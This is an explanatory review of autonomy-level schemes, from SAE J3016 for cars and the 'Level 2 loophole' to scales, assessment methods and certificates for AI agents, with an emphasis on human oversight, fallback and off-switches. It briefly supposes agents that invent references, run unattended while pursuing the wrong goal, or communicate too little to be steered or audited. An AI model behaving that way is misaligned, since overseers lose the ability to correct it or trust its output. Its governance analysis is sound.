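Stayton and Stilgoe argue that people expect numbered categories to have an order, whatever a standard declares. This is their answer to a defense SAE International could make, that its levels are only labels and treating Level 5 as a goal is misuse. The omission of operating conditions from the level number is more clearly a fault, at least when a regulator uses the number alone. J3016 provides a place for these conditions but no common way to write them, so two companies can describe the same street differently.

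One proposal is to drop the numbers and describe the road, the infrastructure, the behaviour of other road users and what the system needs from each. A city would learn more about the real cost this way. But products would be harder to compare, and the description wouldn't by itself determine who is liable after a crash, which regulators need to know.

### The Level 2 loophole

Suppose a state requires a permit and trained test drivers for vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, but not for Level 2. A company developing a driverless taxi puts a person behind the wheel to correct its mistakes, then declares the car Level 2 because a person is supervising it. The company can now test immature software on public roads without a permit. Koopman calls this the Level 2 loophole.

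Under J3016, a prototype has the level its designers are aiming for, so the company's declaration is false and the loophole depends on misusing the standard. But the misuse is hard to detect, because the company assigns the level itself and wants to avoid the permit. An official has to infer the designers' aim from documents, job advertisements and how the car behaves.

Unfinished software sold to customers is harder to classify. The feature is at Level 2 if the company really expects customers to supervise it, even if a future version may not need supervision. If customers are in effect testing a driverless system, they are doing a test driver's job without the training. *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2022) put the test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in this second group. Both descriptions can fit the same car, so asking about intention may not produce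 a clear answer.

A bill introduced in Pennsylvania in January 2022 shows how a law can create the loophole. Its definition of a highly automated vehicle covered Levels 3 to 5, so it left out anything that a company called Level 2. A company could use a level to shift responsibility as well as to avoid a permit. In Koopman's example, a taxi company declares its driverless cars to be Level 3 and has passengers agree, with one click, to press a red button in an emergency. A passenger in the back seat could then be responsible for a crash. Koopman presented this as an extreme reading of the draft, which legislators amended later that month.

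Koopman has proposed several ways to close the loophole. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) proposes separating test vehicles from finished products that work like cruise control, and requiring the test vehicles to follow SAE J3018, a safety standard for road tests. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) proposes a new category for supervised features that can turn at junctions or change motorways, to be regulated together with Level 3. In testimony to the US Congress, Koopman (2023) used the term "computer driver" for any computer that steers continuously, from Level 2 upwards.

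The last two proposals rely on what the car does rather than what its designers intend. This makes them much easier to enforce, because an official can watch a car turn left at a crossroads, but they also cover finished products that may be safe under supervision. J3016 avoids this problem by basing its levels on the designers' intention, which is harder to check.

### Four modes without numbers

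Koopman's fullest alternative has four modes, which are based on the person's role:

| Mode | What the person does | Who is responsible for safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Steers all the time, with help from the car | The driver |
| Supervised automation | Watches the road and intervenes | The driver, unless the car is defective |
| Autonomous operation | Nothing | The automation |
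| Vehicle testing | Supervises a prototype, with special training | The organisation running the test |

Under the testing mode, a prototype no longer counts as an ordinary driver-assistance product just because a person is behind the wheel, which closes the loophole in principle. The mode covers any vehicle that might behave more dangerously than an ordinary licensed driver can handle. Because this criterion is about performance, investigators could use crash records and driving tests to check whether a vehicle meets it. They would still have to decide how many failures show that ordinary drivers can't cope.

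Koopman's modes exclude the weakest part of the SAE scale, where a feature such as traffic-jam driving depends on its user to take over. A person may choose to drive, but the car must never require it for safety. The traffic-jam feature would fit under autonomous operation only if it could stop safely by itself when the user didn't respond, much as the Chinese definition of Level 3 requires.

Supervised automation also has requirements. The car must check that the driver is paying attention, and ordinary drivers must be at least as safe with automated steering as without it. In 2022 Koopman thought that ordinary drivers could not safely supervise cars able to turn at junctions, and that such cars would probably belong in the testing mode. Koopman acknowledged that this was controversial. A car with Mercedes-Benz's point-to-point system, which is Level 2 under SAE International's definitions,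 might count as a test vehicle by that judgement.

A court also needs more than "the automation is responsible". Software can't pay damages, so a law has to name the manufacturer, the owner or the company that runs the service. Even so, a driver can understand the four modes without reading a standard. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), one of the organisations behind the survey that Koopman had criticised, published them in *A User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* as a complement to the SAE levels. Engineers would keep the levels and the public would get the modes. This could work if each feature's mode and level were based on the same facts about the driver's role, but a company could still advertise one and report the other.

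### How laws use the levels

According to R Street's *Coalition provides comments on California’s proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles*, California's draft of September 2016 used the term "autonomous vehicle" 189 times, although SAE International's J3016 advises against it. The testing rules California adopted in 2018 refer to Levels 3 to 5, so the loophole lies at the boundary between Levels 2 and 3. Since 2023 a separate state law has banned manufacturers and dealers from marketing a partly automated feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself. That law deals with misleading names but doesn't require a testing permit for Level 2.

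The US federal government adopted the SAE levels as its own categories. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 features as well as those at higher levels, so a company could no longer avoid all reporting by choosing a lower level. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here's Why That Matters* describes a later change that reduced reporting requirements to help US firms compete. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, NHTSA also proposed a voluntary safety evaluation programme for automated vehicles, and other planned federal changes only adjust existing standards for vehicles without drivers.

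The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 doesn't use SAE numbers. Its test is whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally while no person controls it or watches the road in order to intervene. The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, whereas Koopman's modes don't name who is responsible. A vehicle that needs a driver to watch the road fails the test, so the driver remains responsible, whatever the manufacturer calls the feature. A prototype with an attentive test driver also fails, so dropping the numbers doesn't close the testing loophole by itself. A government that wants to supervise such tests needs a separate rule.

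German law describes driving functions in words, without SAE numbers. Since 2017 it has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while certain functions are on, provided they stay ready to take over. A 2021 law also allowed vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas, overseen by a technical supervisor who can switch the function off. The same law requires a permit for vehicles used to test automated functions under development. This requirement depends on the purpose of the trip, not on a level, so a test vehicle with a safety driver still needs a permit.

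China has instead kept the levels and written a mandatory standard for Level 2 as well. Under its rules, calling a finished product Level 2 changes which safety requirements apply but doesn't remove them. This removes much of the incentive to choose a lower level, though a company may still prefer whichever standard is easier to meet.

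## Writing autonomy levels for AI systems

China can build its rules around driving levels because every car does the same job, whereas one AI agent may book flights while another repairs a company's database, often using the same underlying model. Researchers and companies have still published about a dozen scales for AI systems since 2023, many of them modeled on the levels for cars. The new scales may repeat four weaknesses of the older ones: steps that change several things at once, missing operating conditions, no stated fallback, and a top level that nobody can define.

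### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions of AGI and proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. They cite the SAE levels as their precedent because that standard had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress on self-driving cars.

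Their main table has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Online marketplaces for human labour |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
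| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

These gradings date from September 2023, so they don't apply to current models. ChatGPT was "competent" at short essays but counted as "emerging" overall because it was weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics.

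The boundaries between the general levels are vague. In one passage a system has to reach the required percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, and in another on what would probably be a very high percentage of them. A system that beats the median skilled adult on 60% of tasks would be Competent AGI under the first description but not the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, also finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. It adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats the levels as a first step and proposes a list of cognitive abilities to test.

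### Capability unlocks autonomy but doesn't require it

Morris and colleagues put autonomy in a separate table:

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AI that makes it likely | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | Existing risks |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and AI automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
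| 2: Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the human guides it or does subtasks | Research on protein folding | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
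| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants, still in the future in 2023 | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment |

In their account, better AI "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. In their example, even if Level 5 cars were widely available, driving instructors and examiners would want cars without automation for lessons and licence tests. People might also choose a lower level in bad weather, which could make the sensors unreliable. The drone levels of 2000 could not represent such a choice.

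Morris and colleagues contrast their scale with those of Sheridan and Parasuraman, which they see as describing how much control a designer gives up to a computer. They prefer to describe how people and AI work together, and they agree with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that a system can have both a lot of automation and a lot of human control. But their levels run along a single line from human control to AI control, so a system with a lot of both has no obvious place on the scale.

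Capability also affects the autonomy levels, although the separate table was supposed to prevent this. A program that predicts a protein's structure when a scientist asks for it fits the description of Level 2, since it acts only when a human calls on it, but it seems to be at Level 4 because it performs the task so well. At Level 5, Morris and colleagues assume that the AI acts in line with human intentions without continuous oversight and consults people when it should. Their definition therefore excludes an agent that runs unattended while pursuing the wrong goal, which is the kind of agent a regulator would worry about most. Yet their table lists misalignment as a risk of Level 5.

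### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. Their scale is for developers, and its five levels take their names from the user's role. To separate autonomy from capability, they describe the same agent at every level. It can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

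- **Level 1, operator:** The user plans the work and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports at the click of a button and completes lines of code.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent then reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. If the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references, the user can take over its part.
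- **Level 3, consultant:** The agent leads the work and asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work or take over.
- **Level 4, approver:** The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or confirmation of the report's format.
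- **Level 5, observer:** The agent does the research and writes the report alone. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but can't give it any input.

The comparison shows that a developer can offer one agent at five levels without changing the model or its tools. It also explains why, in June 2025, Feng and colleagues put some fairly early systems at Level 5, the highest level, including The AI Scientist, a program that automates research. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become likely only with Exceptional AGI. The two gradings are compatible because a program can work without its user's involvement and still do the job badly.

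The user's role combines several variables, though. Between Levels 2 and 3, the agent takes the lead in planning, and the user may also lose the ability to take over. Suppose a coding agent plans and does all the work, but its user can take over at any moment. Its planning puts it at Level 3 or higher, but the user's control puts it at Level 2. Approval is another variable. A Level 1 agent needs a request or approval before it acts, and a Level 4 agent needs approval for consequential actions, so an agent that makes its own plans but asks before every step fits neither description.

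The scale also doesn't fully define fallback. At Level 4 the user has to help when the agent can't solve a problem, but the scale doesn't specify what happens if the user is asleep. In the example, the agent can work around a missing access key by changing its analysis, but an agent that pays invoices might have no workaround. At Level 5 the only control is the off-switch, and Feng and colleagues list as an open question what happens after someone uses it. If the invoice agent stops halfway through a batch, it may have paid some suppliers without recording the payments. A Level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition, but this scale has no equivalent requirement for agents.

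The approver resembles the operator at level 5 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, who consents before the computer acts. This is not documented borrowing, since Feng and colleagues cite neither that scale nor J3016, though they do acknowledge Morris and colleagues, who cite both. The shared term "consultant" can be confusing because Morris and colleagues use it for the AI and Feng and colleagues use it for the user.

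### A car scale inside a profile of agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, borrow openly from the car levels. They adapt them into an autonomy scale for AI agents in general, meant to help policymakers and developers match oversight to the kind of agent. The "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person:

| Level | What the AI system can do | What the principal does |
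|---|---|---|
| A.0: None | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: Restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2: Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4: High | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system when those circumstances don't hold |
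| A.5: Full | All tasks | Nothing |

The most important change from J3016 is at A.4, the "high" level. Like SAE Level 4, it applies under specified operating conditions, but it does not require the system to perform its own fallback. The principal is responsible for oversight outside those conditions and if the system behaves abnormally, which is closer to SAE Level 3. A robotaxi that relied on remote staff to take over after a failure would be at Level 3 under J3016 but could still be at A.4.

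The lower levels also depend on how an assessor counts tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at A.3 because it evaluates positions and chooses moves without supervision. But if playing Go is one task, AlphaGo fits A.1. It reaches A.3 only if an assessor divides the game into smaller tasks or gives more weight to its independence than to the number of things it can do. J3016 avoids this problem by listing the parts of the driving task, but nobody has such a list for agents in general.

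Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rely on this scale alone. They describe an agent with four scores, each from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity ranges from a single direct goal to goals the agent sets for itself, and generality ranges from one speciality to every human cognitive task. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but their profiles show that Claude can do far more outside a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not combine the four scores into a total, so they avoid the meaningless totals that troubled the ALFUS group. They point out that a profile can change when a developer gives the same model new tools.

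The efficacy score itself is a combination, however. It comes from the strength of the agent's influence and the kind of environment it acts in:

| Influence | Simulated environment | Acts through people | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the top row, each step down or to the right adds one point, as if all the steps were equal. An agent with complete control of a computer simulation scores 3, as does a robot that can make a few simple movements in a real factory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue elsewhere that agents confined to a simulation may need only basic controls, while agents in the physical world need comprehensive safety measures. A regulator who saw only the score of 3 couldn't tell which applied. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the table a rough guide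 whose weights may need to change, but reporting the two parts separately would solve the problem without any weights.

### Separate scores for ability and permission

In July 2026 Zheng and colleagues published a scale they had written for ExxonMobil's internal reviews of AI projects. It has five levels of allowed autonomy and five of capability. They abbreviate the capability levels as ACL, which is also the abbreviation for the Air Force's unrelated autonomous control levels.

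| Allowed autonomy | What the person and the agent do | Capability | What the agent is able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: Hands on | The person calls the agent for one limited task at a time | C1: Tool | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning |
| A2: Instructions on | The agent advises and the person acts | C2: Adviser | Reason well enough to help with decisions |
| A3: Eyes on | The agent carries out several steps under supervision | C3: Junior operator | Plan and use tools for a defined task |
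| A4: Mind on | The person sets goals and limits but doesn't approve steps | C4: Senior operator | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal |
| A5: Mind off | The person sets policies and the agent makes the decisions | C5: Plant manager | Monitor, adapt and run a whole operation |

An agent's capability level limits its autonomy level, so an agent at C4 can't go above A4. Reviewers lower the autonomy level from there until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

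Two systems in use at the company illustrate this. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. A supervising agent sends work to four specialised agents, each at C3. When someone asks the system to fix missing data, it detects the gap, looks for the cause in the logs and starts a repair job. Zheng and colleagues put the combined system at C4 because it can pursue a goal through several stages, which none of its parts does alone. They limit it to A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data without anyone noticing. A person monitors the results and approves important actions.

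The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It passes each question to one specialist agent instead of planning a longer project, so it is at C3. It may only advise, which puts it at A2. Its answers can't be checked against an independent record, and wrongly sized equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

A reader of "C4, allowed A3" knows that the limit is a decision, not a technical shortcoming. The company can later raise or lower the permission without reassessing the agent's ability. Among the AI scales, this one most clearly resolves the old confusion between what a machine can do and what it is allowed to do. The two cases illustrate the method but don't show that two groups of reviewers would choose the same levels, a question Zheng and colleagues leave to future work.

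The allowed levels still have problems of their own:

- The order of A1 and A2 is doubtful. An agent at A1 may carry out a small task when someone calls it, while an agent at A2 may only give advice. For anyone worried about unwanted actions, A1 is the higher level.
- A3 covers different kinds of control. A person may approve an action beforehand, or the agent may act first if someone can reverse the action or limit the damage. On Sheridan's ladder, asking first and acting first are different levels.
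- The ceiling rules out some simple, independent programs. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent, which can run unattended all day, would probably be at C1 and therefore need a person to call it for each task.

Fallback is clearer in the middle of the scale than at the top. At A3 a supervisor can interrupt the work, and at A4 people remain available for exceptions. At A5 the agent acts without human intervention, and there are no routine ways to reverse its actions. The organisation is accountable for a failure, but that doesn't provide a way to stop a faulty agent.

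Zheng and colleagues cite J3016 and recommend Sheridan and Verplank's work to anyone who wants to refine the boundaries between levels. Their labels "hands on" and "eyes on" resemble the car industry's "hands-off" and "eyes-off", but they present the labels as descriptions of the human's role, not as borrowed terms.

### The same numbers with different meanings

Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposed a scale for companies that deploy agents. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, deliberately copies the six-level structure of J3016:

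- **Level 0:** The AI gives information or recommendations, and people carry out every action.
- **Level 1:** The AI carries out each action after a person approves it.
- **Level 2:** A person approves a whole plan, such as dozens of changes to a program, and the AI carries it out.
- **Level 3:** The AI decides and acts within set boundaries, and asks a person about anything outside them.
- **Level 4:** The AI acts across a broad area while people watch for anomalies and step in if necessary.
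- **Level 5:** The AI sets its own goals and may change its own behaviour, with only strategic oversight.

Up to Level 3, the levels differ mainly in how much a person approves at once, whether an action, a plan or a set of boundaries. Level 3 also defines the conditions in which the agent may act and what it does outside them. An agent might approve expenses of up to $1,000 and pause for a human decision on anything larger. Reavis wants software to enforce such limits, because a rule against changing a company's live systems offers little protection if the agent still has access to them.

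Reavis's levels stop matching the car levels at Level 4. An SAE Level 4 car has a defined domain and needs nobody to watch it, whereas Reavis's Level 4 agent has no narrow boundaries and may need monitoring around the clock, with someone ready to shut it down. A manager who knows the car levels could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent can be left alone. Reavis believes that regulators, manufacturers and consumers all understand the SAE levels, but the survey by Seppelt and colleagues suggests that consumers don't, so the familiar numbers may help less than he hopes.

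*Data Agents* (2026) has a similar problem with names. Its six levels for software that manages and analyses data are, by its own account, inspired by J3016:

- **L0:** No autonomy.
- **L1:** The agent responds to single prompts and keeps no memory between them.
- **L2, partial autonomy:** It can also interact with databases, code and other tools.
- **L3, conditional autonomy:** It designs and runs whole data processes under human supervision.
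- **L4, high autonomy:** It needs neither supervision nor explicit instructions.
- **L5, full autonomy:** It invents new methods, as a creative data scientist might.

SAE called its Level 3 "conditional" until 2026, but nobody has to supervise an SAE Level 3 car while the automated driving feature is working. The AI scale also uses different criteria to separate its levels. L1 and L2 differ in what the agent can use, L3 and L4 in whether a person supervises it, and L4 and L5 in how inventive it is. An agent that works unsupervised for a year with standard methods stays at L4, and one that invents a method under supervision has no clear level.

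*Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) departs further from the SAE driving levels. It cites both those levels and Morris and colleagues as inspiration for its five levels of robots, which range from machines that do a single task to all-purpose helpers. A robot's level depends on its senses, cognitive abilities, speed of response and ability to generalise. The levels don't include the human's role, which is the main thing the SAE levels describe.

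### Operating conditions and fallback for software

Other writers have adapted the parts of J3016 that matter more than its numbers. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) replaces the operational design domain with the domain in which a policy is valid, and the minimal risk condition with a return to an earlier, stable state. Its five levels are for a company's information systems:

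| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0: Passive | Triggers no actions |
| 1: Assisted | Runs routine scripts when a person starts them |
| 2: Supervised | Recommends actions from a fixed list, and a person decides |
| 3: Conditional | Carries out actions of low or moderate importance and refers cases outside its domain to people |
| 4: Governed autonomous | Also carries out highly important actions within a limited domain |

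At Level 3 the company needs enough capacity to handle the cases the system refers to people. J3016 has no comparable requirement because each car normally has its own user, whereas one employee may be responsible for 50 agents. A fallback that works for one request an hour can fail if 20 arrive together. The scale's highest level also covers only a limited domain, so nobody has to define a system that works everywhere. The scale's weakness is that it relies on returning to a stable state, which isn't always possible. For example, a company can't undo a sent email the way it can restore yesterday's version of a database.

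*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) applies the same two ideas to software that an AI agent is allowed to revise. People set the purpose and the rules that must always hold, and the agent may change anything within those limits. Every revised version comes with a fallback that someone has already verified. Suppose an agent rewrites a website's rules for storing frequently used pages. If the new rules fail, the website goes back to the verified ones, so its worst performance should be no worse than it would be under those. In practice, this also depends on detecting the failure in time.

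*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) defines four autonomy levels for agents that run computer networks: copilot, analyst, planner–executor and closed-loop controller. For each level, it specifies the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must provide, the checks it must pass, its budget, and its duties for introducing and recording changes, so an engineer can derive actual settings from the level. The underlying rule, that failures become more serious as autonomy rises, is a qualitative judgement rather than a measurement.

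### What belongs at the top

Most of these scales end with "full" autonomy, but they define it differently. Feng and colleagues define it as the user being unable to contribute, Reavis as the AI setting its own goals, and *Data Agents* as the system inventing new methods. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the system performing "all tasks" without oversight. That could mean all of the system's own tasks, which would make a thermostat fully autonomous, or every task that anyone might want done, which no assessor could finish checking.

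*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to solve this with numerical thresholds. Its levels run from AAI-0, fixed automation, through AI agents, self-improving AI and "Baby AGI" to AAI-4, full AGI. Autonomy is one of several scores. A system counts as self-improving, for example, only if its capability for a given amount of resources keeps growing for at least seven days in a row in at least one field. Anyone with the data can check that, but seven days is a default setting, and a threshold of six or 30 days would be just as easy to check.

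AAI-0 requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted work, while AAI-1 requires only 0.5 on a limited set of tasks. The lower level has the higher threshold because following a script is easier. A simple program can be very independent, like the washing machine in the ALFUS discussions.

A scale can also avoid an unlimited top level altogether. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines autonomy separately from permission to take part in an action and has five levels:

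- **A0:** Observe only.
- **A1:** Analyse, recommend and propose actions.
- **A2:** Carry out a consequential action after a person approves it or an equivalent outside check confirms it.
- **A3:** Act alone within limited authority.
- **A4:** Also delegate limited authority to other agents.

An administrator can test for A4 by checking whether the agent can pass on its authority. But delegation is a new variable, and a company might want an agent that assigns work to others but still needs approval for every payment. That agent would be at A4 for delegation and A2 for action. The paper presents its levels as specific to one system.

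Several writers include a top level that they advise against using. Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for companies today because the necessary controls don't exist. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider A.5 desirable unless the system is contained, aligned with human aims and limited in its capabilities. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against building such agents because the risks to people are most severe when no human constraints remain. Feng and colleagues see a possible use for their top level in closed environments, or where a user's input would make the result worse. These warnings matter because a numbered scale can make its highest level look like the goal, as Stayton and Stilgoe found with cars.

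### One agent on five scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, takes the simplest approach. *Defining AI Agents*, which sets several scales side by side, reproduces its four levels of "action autonomy":

- **None:** The system recommends and a human decides whether to act.
- **Low:** The system suggests an action and carries it out only if a human approves.
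- **Medium:** The system acts unless a human stops it.
- **High:** The system acts without human involvement.

The levels come from the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), a study of how people define AI agents. They differ only in how much power the human has over an action. Three closely match levels 4 to 6 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, and the fourth covers everything above level 6. This similarity doesn't establish that the OECD borrowed them. The single top level avoids Sheridan's doubtful distinctions between kinds of report. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the study also separates autonomy from the ability to form goals, so a thermostat can act independently without being an advanced agent. The four levels don't include operating conditions or a fallback, and "unless a human stops it" doesn't specify how long the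 human has to intervene.

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices. It could let the agent only recommend payments, let it pay after an employee approves each one, or let it pay small invoices alone and refer large ones to an employee. The five scales would grade these arrangements roughly as follows:

| Scale | Recommends only | Pays after each approval | Pays alone within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
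| OECD | None | Low | Medium, if someone can stop it |
| Reavis | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | A2 | A3 | A4 |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 | 1, if the user does the planning | 4 |

An "A2" agent at ExxonMobil can't make payments, while an "A2" agent under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* can make them once it has approval. A contract that specifies only "A2" could therefore give an agent access to a bank account that one side didn't intend it to have.

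None of these scales has the standing that J3016 has for cars. Morris and colleagues' levels come from Google DeepMind, Zheng and colleagues' from one company and Feng and colleagues' from a university. Reavis invited comments on an unfinished idea and wondered whether three levels might be enough. The OECD published its levels in a working paper, not as a rule for its members. However, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to help grade the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves. It also places those levels in a line of work that began with Sheridan and Verplank, although Feng and colleagues don't cite that scale.

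Standards bodies have addressed related topics. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a general vocabulary for AI, includes a clause on autonomy and automation. ISO (2025) provides a full set of levels of automation and autonomy, but for earth-moving machinery. Like J3016, it defines terms and sets no requirements for the machines.

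## Assigning a level to an AI agent and checking it

A carmaker assigns a level to a driving feature based on what it knows about the design. This works less well for an AI agent, because customers can change what the agent is allowed to do after they buy it. The same coding agent might ask before every command in one office and run unattended in another. To determine its level, an evaluator can inspect the software to see what the agent is permitted to do, test it with a user standing by to see how much help it needs, or observe people using it to see how much attention they give it. Because these methods measure different things, they may give different answers.

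### Inspecting the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, rate agents without running them, which is cheap and avoids the risk that an agent does damage during the assessment. They tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework that connects language models to tools and to each other. An assessor searches the code for certain settings and scores five attributes:

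| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | The internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No set end |
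| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Actions and environment describe the impact an agent could have, and the other attributes describe oversight. The result is a profile with no total.

Three researchers scored ten applications and agreed on a final result for each. Eight could run any code, and seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement. GraphRAG_Ollama and GPT-Academic got the lowest because they always consult the user. A scale based on approval alone would put these two at the same level, even though GPT-Academic can run any code on its host computer and GraphRAG_Ollama has only ready-made tools in a restricted environment.

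The researchers' separate scores agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools, which the standard settings don't show. This is a serious weakness because a regulator would probably want to know first what an agent can do.

The scores for human involvement also need care. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, GraphRAG_Ollama and Dream Team, in which one component agent needs a person and the others do not. Their scoring rule gives mixed settings the middle score, but their results put GraphRAG_Ollama at the lowest level and Dream Team at the highest.

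A setting can suggest the wrong level even when it is read correctly. An AutoGen agent set to "always" consult its user may continue after a delay if the developer has also configured an automatic reply. Silence then counts as consent, as at level 6 of the Sheridan–Verplank scale, although the setting suggests level 5. The method also doesn't cover what the agent does when something fails, so it can't fill that gap in the many AI scales that don't specify a fallback.

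### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step but object that it can't capture how a user and an agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user stands by to help. The user may be a person or another AI agent. The aim is to find the least involvement with which the agent succeeds:

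1. Choose a pass mark, such as completing 90% of the tasks.
2. Let the agent work alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at Level 5.
3. If it fails, repeat the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, as at Level 4.
4. Keep adding kinds of help, such as advice and then shared work, until the agent passes.
5. Assign the level from a log of what the user did.

Establishing that an agent is at Level 1 takes five rounds. An assessor can save time by starting at the level they expect and then adding or removing help.

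An agent's level depends on the pass mark. Suppose an agent completes 85% of the tasks alone and 93% when a user approves its actions. With a pass mark of 80% it is at Level 5, and with 90% it is at Level 4. The level also depends on the user, since an experienced programmer might rescue a failing task with one remark, while a beginner would have to take over.

The test also conflicts with Feng and colleagues' own definition, which treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. It can give the same level to an agent that fails alone because it is bad at the job and one that fails alone because its developer made it wait for approval. A program that runs unattended all day but often gets its sums wrong would get a low level, even though nobody takes part in its work. The result is easier to interpret as the amount of help an agent needs for a particular job, which would be useful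 to an employer deciding how many people to assign to that job.

OpenAI has published estimates that resemble the first round of such a test, but for real research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, compared with 23% in March. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An agent that passes alone on one kind of task may therefore need a lot of help with another, so a level based on a test should name the tasks tested.

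### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues would use such tests to support autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency, a non-profit or a company, then runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes.

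Other developers could use the certificates when they combine agents. If every agent in a group is at Level 1, they all wait for instructions. If all are at Level 5, they may communicate so little that nobody can easily steer or audit the group.

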